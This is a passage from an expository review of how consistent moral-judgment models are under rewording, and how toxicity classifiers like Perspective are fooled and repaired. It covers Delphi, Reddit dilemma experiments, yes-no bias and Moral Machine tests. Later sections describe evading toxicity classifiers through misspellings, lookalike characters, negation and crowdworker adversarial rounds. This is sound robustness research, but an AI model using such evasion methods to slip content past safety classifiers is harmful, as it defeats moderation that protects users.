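Both the contradictions and the overall pattern have several limits. The researchers could use Delphi only through its website, and they tested version 1.0.4, which already included some of the developers' fixes. Many of the prompts were abstract statements about moral judgment, but Delphi had learned mostly from everyday actions and rules of thumb, so it might contradict itself less on more familiar questions. The researchers also didn't give people the same ten wordings, so we don't know how often human answers would conflict.

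Fraser and colleagues accept that people are often morally inconsistent, but argue that a model should meet a higher standard. They quote the philosopher Abby Everett Jaques: "An algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy." A deployed model could apply the same contradiction to everyone who uses it, affecting more decisions than one person's inconsistency would.

### The developers' own tests

Delphi's developers call it robust because its verdict changes appropriately when someone adds context. It was correct on 88.7% of their 259 test situations, such as killing a bear to save a child or to please one. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* reports a lead of 16.1 percentage points over GPT-3, which scored 72.6% with 30 worked examples in its prompt. GPT-3 scored 75.4% with only three examples, which reduces the lead to 13.3 points.

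Delphi handled some of these changes well. Delphi and GPT-3 both gave negative verdicts on mowing the lawn late at night, but only Delphi's verdict became positive when the person lived "in the middle of nowhere". Delphi labeled ignoring a friend's phone call as rude, but as acceptable after a fight with that friend. GPT-3's verdicts tended to stay the same as the context became more complicated.

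These edits change the correct label, so they can't test whether a model keeps its verdict when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. A model could give the right answer about killing a bear to save a child and a different one about shooting a bear to protect a child, and this test would miss the inconsistency. The grammatical variants in Delphi's training data cover only a small part of the ways people might phrase the same question.

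In the 2025 article, the developers also tested for social bias by inserting each of 213 social identities into 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which made 8,094 prompts. One template produced statements such as "women have the right to equal pay". Others described violations, such as people being held in slavery, so a model couldn't get a perfect score by agreeing with everything. The developers assumed that everyone should have every right and counted any other answer as bias.

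They then repeated the test with the word "should", as in "women should have the right to equal pay". They also tested Delphi+, a repaired version of the model. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers, with the approximate number in brackets.

| Model | "Have the right" | "Should have the right" |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 1.3% (105) | 0.2% (16) |
| Delphi+ | 0.7% (57) | 0.1% (8) |

Delphi's overall error rate was 1.3%, but the rate varied widely between groups. Delphi made no errors for gender or sexual orientation, while its error rate for socioeconomic groups, such as poor and homeless people, was about 6%. It also made errors about wealthy people, though fewer than about poor people.

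Adding "should" removed most of the errors, which Jiang and colleagues take as a sign that Delphi had learned people's aspirations for a fairer world. But without "should", a statement like "People from North Korea have the right to free speech" could be a claim about their legal situation, and rejecting it might be correct. The improvement could therefore come from the clearer question as well as from Delphi's sensitivity to a single word.

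To build Delphi+, the developers selected 78,131 queries from the public demonstration. About 13,000 concerned gender, 16,000 race and 30,000 other identities, such as religion and nationality. At least three annotators reviewed Delphi's answer to each query and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. The developers then trained Delphi+ on these judgments and the Norm Bank.

Delphi+ made about half as many errors in the rights test, while its accuracy on the Norm Bank barely changed. The new training queries were real questions people had asked in the public demonstration that exposed the problem. But the rights test covers many of the same identities as the new training data, so the result shows only that training on a weak subject can improve answers about that subject. It does not show whether Delphi+ was more consistent when someone reworded an unrelated question.

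The developers also admit that Delphi has limited knowledge of other cultures. It described greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it called eating with the left hand normal in India and Sri Lanka, where many people consider it unclean. The developers acknowledge that Delphi sometimes makes mistakes people rarely would, and say it isn't ready to guide everyday moral decisions.

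### Averaged judgments and reflective equilibrium

Talat and colleagues object to predicting moral judgments from crowdsourced examples at all. In their view, better accuracy would not solve the problem, because even a perfect model would only reproduce the opinions that the people who supplied its training data held at the time.

Talat and colleagues base their argument on the difference between descriptive ethics, which covers what people believe, and normative ethics, which concerns what they ought to do. A survey can record that people disagree, but Delphi gives a verdict on a new situation, which the researchers argue is normative whatever its developers intend. A description can usefully include conflicting opinions, but a normative system can't adopt them all without contradicting itself. Talat and colleagues conclude that a model trained on diverse moral judgments must be an inconsistent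 normative model.

They also deny that averaging can turn these opinions into a good moral view. In a well-known contest to guess the weight of an ox, the average guess was close to the real weight. Averaging worked there because the ox had a measurable weight. Moral questions have no comparable measurement, and a majority may hold a plainly unjust view. They cite discrimination against Roma people, which has majority support in some parts of Europe. Societies change such views through debate, but a model can't take part in debate or be held responsible for its answers.

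A small invented example shows how a majority can be inconsistent even if every individual is consistent. Three people answer these questions about someone who wants to skip a party:

| Rater | Is breaking this kind of promise wrong? | Would skipping the party break one? | Is skipping the party wrong for that reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
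| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's third answer follows from their first two, but the majority's does not, so a model that learned the majority answers perfectly would also learn the contradiction. This supports the objection for models that have to answer several connected questions.

Averaging can't explain every contradiction that Fraser and colleagues found, however. Suppose every rater gives the same answer to two wordings, x and x′, of one question. If rₖ(x) is the answer of rater k, and there are K raters, then:

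(1/K) Σₖ rₖ(x) = (1/K) Σₖ rₖ(x′)

The average must also be the same for both wordings. If each rater answers a claim and its exact negation consistently, a majority can't reject both. Delphi's rejection of both "can never be wrong" and "may be wrong" must therefore have another cause. Perhaps the raters were sensitive to wording, or different people judged similar training examples. The model may also have failed to learn how the two sentences are related.

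Talat and colleagues also argue that short texts are often ambiguous and leave out details that matter, a criticism that fits these wording errors better. "Should I do my homework?" may be a question about someone's wishes, goals or duties, and only the last is clearly moral. Delphi also gave the verdict "it's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, a health risk rather than a moral offence. Two phrasings that suggest different kinds of question could easily get different answers, even from raters who agree about ethics.

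The developers reply with an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951, he proposed looking for patterns in people's judgments about particular cases, which is roughly what Delphi does. He later argued that people should revise principles that conflict with judgments they have good reason to keep, and vice versa, until the two fit together. He called this state reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as the first half of this process and admit that it does not complete the second. They also cite research showing that societies agree on many moral matters, so disagreement need not make the project hopeless.

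This is a reasonable answer to the claim that conflicting judgments can never contribute to a coherent system. But someone still has to choose the principles and decide which judgments to give up, so Talat and colleagues' concern about who makes those choices and how others could challenge them remains.

Reflective equilibrium helps with wording only if one of the principles is that two descriptions of the same act must get the same verdict. The developers built an experimental system, Delphi-Hybrid, that partly applies this principle. GPT-3 paraphrases the question, and Delphi judges the original, its paraphrases and its separate parts. The system adds verdicts from rules based on the work of the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". It then looks for the set of verdicts that maximises:

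Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + Σᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − xᵢ − xⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the system keeps verdict i and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is 3 for Delphi's verdict on the original question or a paraphrase, and 1 for a verdict on part of the question or one from a rule. For each pair of conflicting verdicts, xᵢⱼ can be 1 only if the system drops at least one of them. The final answer is the majority verdict among those the system keeps.

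Suppose Delphi labels the original question acceptable but three paraphrases wrong, and one rule also labels the action wrong. Keeping all five verdicts gives a total of 13. Dropping the original gives 10 for the remaining verdicts plus 4 for the resolved conflicts, or 14, so the system drops it and answers "wrong". If Delphi instead labels all four wordings acceptable, dropping the rule gives 12 + 4 = 16, and the system answers "acceptable". With these weights, the system can correct an error in one wording, but a single rule isn't enough to correct an error in all four.

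Delphi-Hybrid's accuracy was 3.7 percentage points higher than Delphi's on difficult, morally charged queries from the public demonstration, and 2 points lower on the Norm Bank. These figures measure agreement with human verdicts, not how often Delphi-Hybrid's answer changed when someone rephrased a question. The method depends on GPT-3 and a set of filters to recognise sentences that mean the same thing. If a paraphrase drops a morally important detail, the system may treat a justified difference between two verdicts as a contradiction and remove the correct one.

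## Controlled rewording experiments on moral judgment

Controlled experiments measure how often a change of wording alters a moral verdict by changing one feature of a scenario and comparing the verdicts before and after. Fraser and colleagues found contradictions in Delphi's answers, but their questionnaires did not measure this rate. In an experiment with 2,939 everyday dilemmas from Reddit, language models mostly kept their verdicts after trivial edits but changed many more when researchers retold the story in a different voice or asked for the answer in a different form.

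### Classifiers trained on moral data sets

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a collection of labelled scenarios. The collection includes a hard test set made by adversarial filtering, which keeps scenarios that trained models are likely to get wrong. Because the filter selects scenarios without rewording them, a low score on the hard set doesn't show whether a model would change its judgment of a scenario if the scenario were reworded.

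In *Despite "super-human" performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics and safety* (2022), Albrecht, Kitanidis and colleagues report that a language model could beat human accuracy on part of the ETHICS benchmark, but that small changes to the scenarios could still reverse its judgments.

Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, ran a more detailed test on Moral Stories, a data set by Emelin and colleagues. Each story gives a social norm, a situation, a person's intention, and a moral and an immoral way to pursue it, with the consequences of each. Emelin's team had trained a classifier that distinguished moral from immoral actions with 99.8% accuracy. Fitzgerald's copy, based on the language model RoBERTa, scored 99.55%. He then edited the first 333 stories in several ways.

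| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Items | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names or genders swapped | No | 324 | 100% |
| Social norm replaced | No | 333 | 98.2% |
| Story wrongly states that the action was moral or immoral | No | 227 | 77.1% |
| Story wrongly implies it | No | 101 | 59.4% |
| Setting changed | Yes | 35 | 71.4% |
| Behaviour changed | Yes | 107 | 51.4% |
| Occupation changed | Yes | 15 | 53.3% |
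| Object changed | Yes | 23 | 26.1% |

The label-changing edits could be as short as three to five words. In one story, a child gives her classmates cigarettes, and Fitzgerald changed the cigarettes to candy cigarettes. Accuracy on all 188 edits of this kind was 51.6%.

That figure does not mean the classifier was guessing. It was right about nearly every original story, and each of these edits reversed the correct label, so a classifier that ignored the edits would have scored close to 0%. This one changed its verdict after about half of the edits, but after only six of the 23 that changed the object.

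A classifier can fail to change its verdict when it should or change it without reason, as Perspective did with negation and misspelling respectively. To measure both errors, let S be the share of label-changing edits that change the verdict, and let F be the flip rate after label-preserving rewordings. A good classifier has an S near 1 and an F near 0. A classifier that always answers "wrong" has a perfect F of 0, but its S is also 0. One that tosses a coin has an S and an F of 0.5. The difference S − F is 0 for both classifiers because neither responds to what happened in the story.

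For Fitzgerald's classifier, S, which reflects its response to changes that matter morally, is about 0.516, and the classifier missed many of these changes. F, which reflects its response to stories that wrongly state or imply a moral judgment, is about 0.284, only 0.23 lower. The classifier was swayed, for example, when a story said that someone "behaves morally" by shooting a man over a parking space. Training a classifier to give steadier answers could reduce F but also lower S.

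Some edits meant to preserve the correct label may have changed it. Fitzgerald compares "throwing away children's clothes" with throwing away clothes that could have gone to poor children. The longer version suggests that the person could easily have donated them, and he accepts that people might judge it differently. This was a course project, several groups are very small, and Fitzgerald decided which edits reversed the correct label. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the finding that the classifier overlooked many important changes is fairly secure.

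### Reddit dilemmas in altered versions

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports the largest experiment with everyday dilemmas. It uses 2,939 posts from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four language models released in 2024 and 2025 judged each post. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict.

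Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that took no part in the judging, wrote 11 altered versions of each post:

- Three made surface edits. They removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant one.
- Two changed the narration. One kept the first person but removed the forum's own vocabulary, and the other told the story in the third person, calling the poster "the main person".
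- Six added a short persuasive cue, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

Two reviewers checked 100 altered posts. Both thought that every post kept the central conflict, and 94 passed every check for unintended changes and natural wording. The models then produced 129,156 judgments of altered posts, and the researchers compared each with the same model's most common verdict from three judgments of the original post.

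| Model | Originals with differing verdicts in three readings | Flips after surface edits | Flips after persuasive cues | Flips after changed narration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| Average | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

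#### Allowing for random variation

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compare their results with a noise floor, as Zhou and colleagues do in their test of safety judges. Their floor is the share of unedited originals that receive differing verdicts when judged more than once, which ranges from about 4% to 13%. Surface edits flip 7.5% of verdicts, and they conclude that this rate lies largely within the noise.

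They compare the two rates and do not subtract one from the other. The comparison makes the surface edits look more harmless than they were, because the rates measure different things. The noise floor counts any disagreement among three readings, whereas a flip means that one new reading differs from the majority of the three. Suppose a model has only two possible verdicts and gives the less common one with probability q. The chance of any disagreement among three readings is:

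1 − q³ − (1 − q)³ = 3q(1 − q)

If q is 0.03, this comes to 8.7%, but a fourth reading of the same text would differ from the majority only about 3.2% of the time. For any q, random variation produces one-third to two-thirds as many flips as expected from the noise floor.

For the average model, this means 2.8% to 5.5% of verdicts would have flipped without any edit, compared with the 7.5% that flipped after surface edits. The edits therefore probably had a small effect of their own. GPT-4.1's flip rate of 7.3% was well above even its unadjusted noise floor of 3.9%.

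The effect of changed narration is much too large to be random variation. Subtracting the entire noise floor overcorrects, but still leaves 13 to 20 percentage points for each model. DeepSeek's judgments flipped almost 10 points more often than GPT-4.1's, but the subtraction removes nearly all of that gap, so DeepSeek's judgments may simply be more erratic.

Another test measured how certain the models were about individual posts. Each model judged 200 original posts 15 times, and the researchers calculated the normalised entropy of its verdicts:

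NE = −(1 / log 5) Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of readings that gave verdict k, and 5 is the number of possible verdicts. NE is 0 if every reading gives the same verdict and 1 if all five verdicts are equally common. A two-to-one split between two verdicts gives an NE of about 0.40.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts on posts with higher entropy (NE) flipped more often after an edit. Their fitted curves predict a flip rate of 15% to 25% at an NE of 0.05 and 35% to 55% at 0.4. They infer that edits change the verdict in ambiguous cases. But an NE of 0.4 can mean that a model's verdicts are split two to one, in which case two readings of the same unedited post would differ 44% of the time. Most flips on these posts could therefore have happened without an edit. At an NE of 0.05, two readings differ only about 3% of the time, so most flips on those posts seem to come from the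 edits.

#### Whether changed narration keeps the moral facts

The 24.3% average combines two kinds of edit. Retelling the story in the third person flipped 27.3% of the verdicts. Keeping the first person but removing the forum's vocabulary, such as changing "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" to "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?", flipped 21.3%. Much of the effect therefore doesn't depend on who tells the story. A model may associate the forum's abbreviations with the many similar posts in its training data, where readers usually side with the poster.

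Some flips may also have come from differences in the instructions rather than from the story. The paper describes the instructions as tailored to each format in one place and as identical in another.

A third-person version can also change what a reader has reason to believe. A sensible reader may doubt "I asked politely" because it is one person's account of their own behaviour, whereas "The main person asked politely" sounds like an established fact. In one published example, the retelling turned "my ex" and "he" into "their partner", which hides the man's gender and makes it less obvious that the relationship had ended. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that changing the point of view can subtly alter how responsible or deliberate someone seems.

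The reviewers checked that the conflict was the same in both versions, but no group of people judged who was to blame in each. Some of the changed verdicts may therefore be reasonable, though this is less likely when the only change is from "AITA" to "Am I at fault".

Across all the altered posts, 58% of verdict flips moved the narrator from blameless to at least partly to blame, or the reverse. This share was 28% for GPT-4.1 and 78% for Qwen. Verdicts that blamed only the other party were the most stable, while those that blamed everyone or no one changed most easily.

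#### Persuasive cues

The persuasive cues can't be counted as label-preserving, because some add evidence. A narrator who admits to having reacted this way before gives readers a reason to blame them more, and the models did so. Saying that other people blamed the narrator had the largest effect, raising the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points.

Self-justifying statements raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 points across all posts. In one post, a man had tried to talk his anxious girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea. Three of the four models originally blamed no one. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question, three models blamed him, and Claude called him "paternalistic". The new sentence adds no information about what he did, but it removes his expression of doubt, and some human readers would also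 hold that against him.

#### Changing the instructions

The researchers also kept the posts the same and changed how they asked for a verdict. In the main experiment, they asked the model for a verdict followed by an explanation. In other versions, they asked for the explanation first, moved the instructions into the system prompt (a separate message for standing instructions), or gave the model the post with no instructions.

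This test used 1,200 posts, most of them already altered, and produced 14,400 judgments. The protocols with explicit instructions agreed only 67.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.55. On the 100 unaltered posts, asking for an explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts on average, and moving the instructions changed 22.5%. The models had different weaknesses. For example, moving the instructions changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11% of Claude's.

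Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the protocol matters more than any change to the story, but their samples don't allow such a direct comparison. They chose the 1,200 posts in the smaller sample so that GPT-4.1's verdicts fell equally into four categories. Only a quarter of those verdicts therefore blamed the other party, compared with 55.6% in the main experiment, and verdicts of this kind were the most stable. The smaller sample has a larger share of borderline cases, so any change would have flipped verdicts more often there.

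Without instructions, the share of the models' verdicts that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21.0% of the answers to unaltered posts gave no clear verdict. A smaller language model sorted these free-form answers into the five categories, and two people doing the same task agreed on only 66.1% of a sample, so the exact flip rate of 55% is doubtful. The fall in blame is too large to dismiss, and it matters because people who want advice usually describe their problem without listing possible verdicts.

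Longer reasoning didn't solve the problem. Four models that reason at length before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts on this sample.

### Answering "no" to opposite questions

Moral tests often ask for a yes or no, which introduces another source of inconsistency. Someone who approves of an action should answer "yes" when asked whether they approve of it and "no" when asked whether they oppose it. *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports that language models often gave the same answer to both questions. This yes-no bias was far larger than the framing effects the study found in people.

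They also found an omission bias, a preference for harm caused by doing nothing over harm caused by acting. A "no" to "Should I divert the trolley?" could reflect either this bias or a general tendency to answer "no". Asking whether to leave the trolley alone helps to distinguish them, because omission bias should then lead to a "yes".

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated several causes of the yes-no bias. Huang collected 1.35 million answers to 20 established dilemmas from ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, run with different amounts of reasoning. In each dilemma, one option harms someone or breaks a moral rule for the greater good.

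The basic calculation uses two probabilities. Let p₊ be the probability that the model favours this course when "yes" is the answer that favours it, and p₋ the probability when "no" favours it. Then:

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

Here z is the model's opinion and b is the bias from the answer format. Suppose a model says "yes" 30% of the time when asked whether it approves and also 30% of the time when asked whether it opposes. Then p₊ is 0.3 and p₋ is 0.7, so z is 0 and b is −0.4. The model favours neither course but has a strong bias towards answering "no". An evaluator who asked only the first question would conclude that the model usually disapproves.

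Huang also reversed the order of the two answers, which separates b into a preference for a word and a preference for a position. With "yes" printed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a b of −0.91, close to the limit of −1. Of this, −0.70 came from a preference for the word "no" and −0.21 from a preference for the answer printed last. With "no" printed first, the position preference favoured "yes" instead, and b shrank to −0.49.

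GPT-5.6 Luna appeared almost free of bias on the same test when it used no extra reasoning, with a b of −0.08. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with the labels A and B, varying which label stood for which answer and which came first. With these labels, Luna had a pull of +0.42 towards whichever answer affirmed the question. Answering "yes" to a yes-no question always affirms it, so a pull towards the word "no" and a pull towards affirming may have cancelled out in the original test. Luna would have ranked among the least biased models on a test that only reversed the question.

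Every configuration had at least one measurable bias, and newer models were not consistently better. Claude Opus 5 had only small biases at its maximum reasoning setting, but clear ones without extended reasoning. There were 1.35 million answers, but each comparison used at most 18 dilemmas, which makes the estimates for individual models less certain.

The same study found that the models had fairly stable opinions when the answer format interfered less. Huang asked them to rate each course of action on numerical scales, using 24 combinations of scale, wording and direction. The typical spread between equivalent versions was 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. Huang also let the models answer in their own words and had other models record which course they had chosen. These choices agreed well with the ratings (median correlation 0.87). A model that gives contradictory yes-no answers may therefore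 still have a consistent view of the dilemma.

### Option labels and the order of arguments

In other experiments, models chose between two outcomes or discussed a dilemma over several messages. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) used the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose which of two groups dies. Takemoto had earlier concluded that most language models shared human preferences such as saving people over pets.

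Oh and Demberg found a flaw in how Takemoto's program arranged the options. For instance, the outcome that saved more people appeared as Case 1 about three-quarters of the time, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would seem to favor saving more lives. Llama 2, a small Meta model, chose mostly by label. It preferred "Case 1" under the original labels and almost always chose "(B)" when the labels were "(A)" and "(B)".

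The researchers balanced the options and presented each of 50,000 dilemmas in 16 ways. They switched labels, reversed the order of the outcomes, changed punctuation and slightly reworded the instructions.

| Model | Average answers changed, Case 1 and Case 2 | Average answers changed, (A) and (B) | Same choice in all 16 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 47.8% | 57.8% | 0% |
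| Mistral, 7 billion | 19.7% | 41.3% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 34.1% | 41.6% | 1.28% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 16.4% | 25.4% | 12.61% |

As with the label flip rates of guard models, the last column looks worse partly because a model has many chances to change its answer, here 15. If each rewording of a dilemma independently changed the 70-billion-parameter model's answer 21% of the time, only about 3% of its choices would stay the same across all 15. The actual figure was 12.61%, which suggests that the model had firmer preferences in some dilemmas than in others. Its choices were most consistent in dilemmas between saving more or fewer lives and between saving people or pets.

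The models answered with some randomness, but the comparison doesn't include repeated runs of the original prompt, so it can't show how many changes the rewording caused. Random variation alone can't explain the most extreme results, however. One altered prompt reversed almost 97% of Llama 2's valid answers because the model switched from giving mostly one label to giving mostly another.

Oh and Demberg report that the models were highly accurate across the different prompts when one option killed people and the other spared everyone. The models could therefore follow the instructions and recognise an obvious moral difference. Their answers became unreliable when several considerations conflicted. The models were open, mostly small, and from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current systems.

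Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, tested more recent models in conversations about 200 dilemmas, half about everyday life and half about choices an AI system might face. Each dilemma came with one argument for an action and one against it. A simulated user presented the arguments in either order, together or in separate messages, and sometimes stated a preference or added another consideration. Testing every combination on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro produced 48,000 conversations.

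Another copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro rated each answer from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it). Its ratings exactly matched the human raters' in 86% of the cases checked, while the two humans agreed with each other in 94%.

Reversing the order of the arguments changed whether the model recommended the action in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Presenting them in separate messages instead of together changed the recommendation in 10% to 24%. All four models tended to give more weight to the argument presented last, but this effect was statistically significant only when the arguments came in separate messages and the model had responded to the first before receiving the second.

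The models handled irrelevant information much better. Talk about the weather had no noticeable effect on their final advice. When the user stated a view, the Gemini and GPT models moved 0.04 to 0.13 points towards it on average, or 2% to 6.5% of the full scale. Claude showed no significant shift.

Tennant and colleagues treat order as morally irrelevant, which is true of the two arguments themselves. But in a conversation, people sometimes raise a second point because they disagree with the first answer, and the researchers accept that order might reveal what a user wants. The models also answered each version only once, at the least random setting, so the results don't show how many of the 13% to 22% would have changed anyway if the same conversation had been repeated.

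### Which inconsistencies people share

As Huang points out, survey researchers have known for decades that people's answers also depend on a question's wording, the order of its options and the form of the response. A language model that changes a few borderline verdicts when a question is reworded may be no less consistent than a person. A fair comparison requires giving people the same altered items, which few of these studies did.

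Yes-no bias offers the clearest comparison between people and models. Both respond to framing, but people seldom answer "no" to both a question and its opposite at the rates Cheung's team found in models. People also show omission bias. The title of the team's study describes the models' biases as amplified, so they differ from human biases in strength rather than kind.

Spelling mistakes seem to affect models in ways they don't affect people. Oh and Demberg cite Tjuatja and colleagues, who compared models' survey answers with known patterns in human responses. Typos and scrambled letters, which people are known to cope with, significantly changed the models' answers. The surveys were not specifically about moral dilemmas, but the result resembles the effect of misspelled insults on toxicity classifiers.

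Choosing "(B)" regardless of which group dies is also a much larger order effect than people ordinarily show. Participants in the original Moral Machine experiment had clear overall preferences, such as saving more lives, but they did not judge all 16 of Oh and Demberg's versions, so there is no human flip rate to compare with the models'.

Neither the experiment on changed narration nor the one on arguments in separate messages gave people both versions of the same dilemma, so the human flip rates are unknown. People might also blame a narrator differently when the story is in the third person, or give too much weight to the last argument they hear. If they did so as often as the models, the flip rates of 24.3% for changed narration and 13% to 22% for separate messages would reflect a weakness that the models share with the people whose judgments they learned from.

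## Attempts to make the classifiers robust

Researchers have tried to repair toxicity classifiers by correcting the text before scoring it, building models that process letters instead of words, training on successful attacks, and switching off parts of the network. Most of these repairs worked well against the attack they were designed to stop. Few teams attacked the repaired classifier again, and those that did could still fool it, though it took more effort.

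### Correcting the spelling

Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018), in *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, put a spelling filter in front of Perspective without changing the model. The filter searches each comment for approximate matches to a list of toxic terms, allowing for lookalike characters, repeated letters, and spaces or punctuation inside a word. It replaces "!d10ts" with "idiots", for example, and sends the corrected comment to Perspective.

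They took 24 toxic comments from Perspective's website and made 1,000 altered versions of each at two levels of alteration. At the heavier level, which changed almost every letter of the insults, Perspective's average score fell below 0.5 for 22 of the 24 comments. With the filter, the average was within 0.03 of the original score for 20 of them, and the largest drop was 0.26. The filter roughly doubled the processing time.

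The test favoured the filter because Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano built the filter's word list from the same 24 comments they tested it on, so the list already contained the insults in them. They also used only the kinds of alteration that the filter could undo, and left swapped letters for future work. They report no test on ordinary harmless comments, where a filter that ignores punctuation inside words might turn "he'll" into "hell". Correction software had much less effect on the human-written altered spellings that Le and colleagues collected.

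For negated insults, the filter deleted both the negation and the insult. Removing "NOT idiots" from "If they voted for Hilary they are NOT idiots" lowered the score from 86% to 25%. Some comments still scored high because they contained words missing from the list, such as "dishonest". Like the negation wrapper of Alexiou and Mertoguno, this method treats an insult after "not" as harmless, though it isn't always.

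### Models that read characters

Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe a model with no fixed vocabulary. It takes in text as bytes, the numbers that computers use to store characters, and an English letter is one byte. The model gives each byte a vector and groups neighbouring bytes into blocks of one to four. At each position i, it then computes a weighted average of the blocks:

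vᵢ = Σₖ pₖᵢ xₖᵢ

Here xₖᵢ is the vector for the block of length k at that position, and the weights pₖᵢ add up to 1. Training sets the weights, so the model learns which groups of letters to treat as units.

Like the character-based classifiers that Gröndahl's team tested, this model can recognise the intact parts of a misspelled word, such as "idi" and "iot" in "idiiot". A paraphrase such as "you have sawdust between your ears" has no such overlap with "you're an idiot". Connecting the two requires information about what the words mean, which reading them letter by letter doesn't provide. Reading bytes doesn't help much with Chinese lookalikes either, since 池 and 也 have no byte in common.

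Lees and colleagues tested the model on English comments in which a program had altered up to half of the letters, replacing them with lookalikes or sometimes deleting vowels. All the models they compared did about equally well on unaltered text. The byte model did best at every level of alteration, but its performance still fell as more letters changed. After further training on comments with 30% of their letters altered, its AUC returned to 86.0%, its level on unaltered text. The program chose the letters at random, so these results don't show how well the model would do against someone searching for the most damaging change.

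The larger version of the model had little or no advantage on indirect abuse. On a data set of veiled toxicity, it and a Google model with an ordinary vocabulary both had an AUC of 60.7%, where guessing would give 50%. On ordinary English comments sent to Perspective, its AUC was 97.7%, slightly worse than the 98.2% of a model with a vocabulary built from online comments and slightly better than the 97.4% of the existing Perspective service.

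Jigsaw launched the new model in December 2021 for ten additional languages. English and the other existing languages stayed on their old models at first, so the launch did not immediately change how Perspective handled misspelled English insults.

### Adversarial training as a loop

Adversarial training means training a classifier further on examples that fooled it, with the correct labels. In its ideal form, it would minimise the error on the worst version of every text:

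minimise Σᵢ max L(f(x′), h(x′)), taking the maximum over all x′ in A(xᵢ)

A(xᵢ) is the set of alterations an attacker might make to text xᵢ, h(x′) is the human label and L is the loss. Nobody can check every possible rewording, so researchers train in rounds. An attacker finds texts that the current model gets wrong, people confirm the correct labels, and the team trains a new model on the enlarged dataset. The attacker then starts again on the new model, but the training covers only the texts that attackers have found.

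Some repairs go round this loop only once, including Li and colleagues' training on TextBugger's output and the training that produced Delphi+.

#### Three rounds with crowdworkers

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers, over three rounds, to write messages that a classifier would mark as safe but that would not be acceptable in a friendly conversation with a stranger online. The original classifier was a copy of BERT trained on Wikipedia comments. Workers saw how the model marked each message and had two tries to earn each point. From the second round on, both the original model and the latest one had to mark the message as safe.

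Each round produced 1,000 offensive messages, and the team added nine safe messages for each offensive one. For comparison, they trained a model on 3,000 offensive messages that workers wrote without trying to fool a model. The table gives the F1 score for the offensive class.

| Test messages | Original model | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Trained without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
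| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 | 82.1 |
| Offensive messages written with no model to fool | 68.1 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 83.7 | 88.0 |
| Round 1 attacks | 0.0 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 | 68.6 |
| Round 2 attacks | 0.0 | 0.0 | 64.4 | 62.1 | 31.8 |
| Round 3 attacks | 0.0 | 32.1 | 0.0 | 59.9 | 13.7 |

The zeros follow from the rules, because workers could submit only messages that the models under attack had missed. Training on one round's messages did not prevent the next attack from succeeding. After two rounds of retraining, workers still found 1,000 messages that the latest model missed, although their average scores in the game fell from round to round.

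The attacks changed as obvious insults stopped working. About 18% of the offensive messages written without a model to fool contained profanity, compared with 2.6% in the first round of attacks and 1.2% in the third. The share containing "not" rose from 5.8% in the first round to 9.8% in the third. Training on attacks therefore exposed the model to much more negation and figurative language than ordinary examples did, which explains why 3,000 ordinary offensive messages helped so little against the later attacks.

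Scores on Wikipedia comments fell by 5.3 points, and about one point of that fall also occurred with the ordinary messages. The gains may be somewhat inflated because all the added safe messages came from a collection of friendly small talk, so a model could partly tell the two classes apart by recognising small talk. Each round's test set also had only 100 offensive messages, and the table includes no new attack on the final model.

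#### Four rounds with trained annotators

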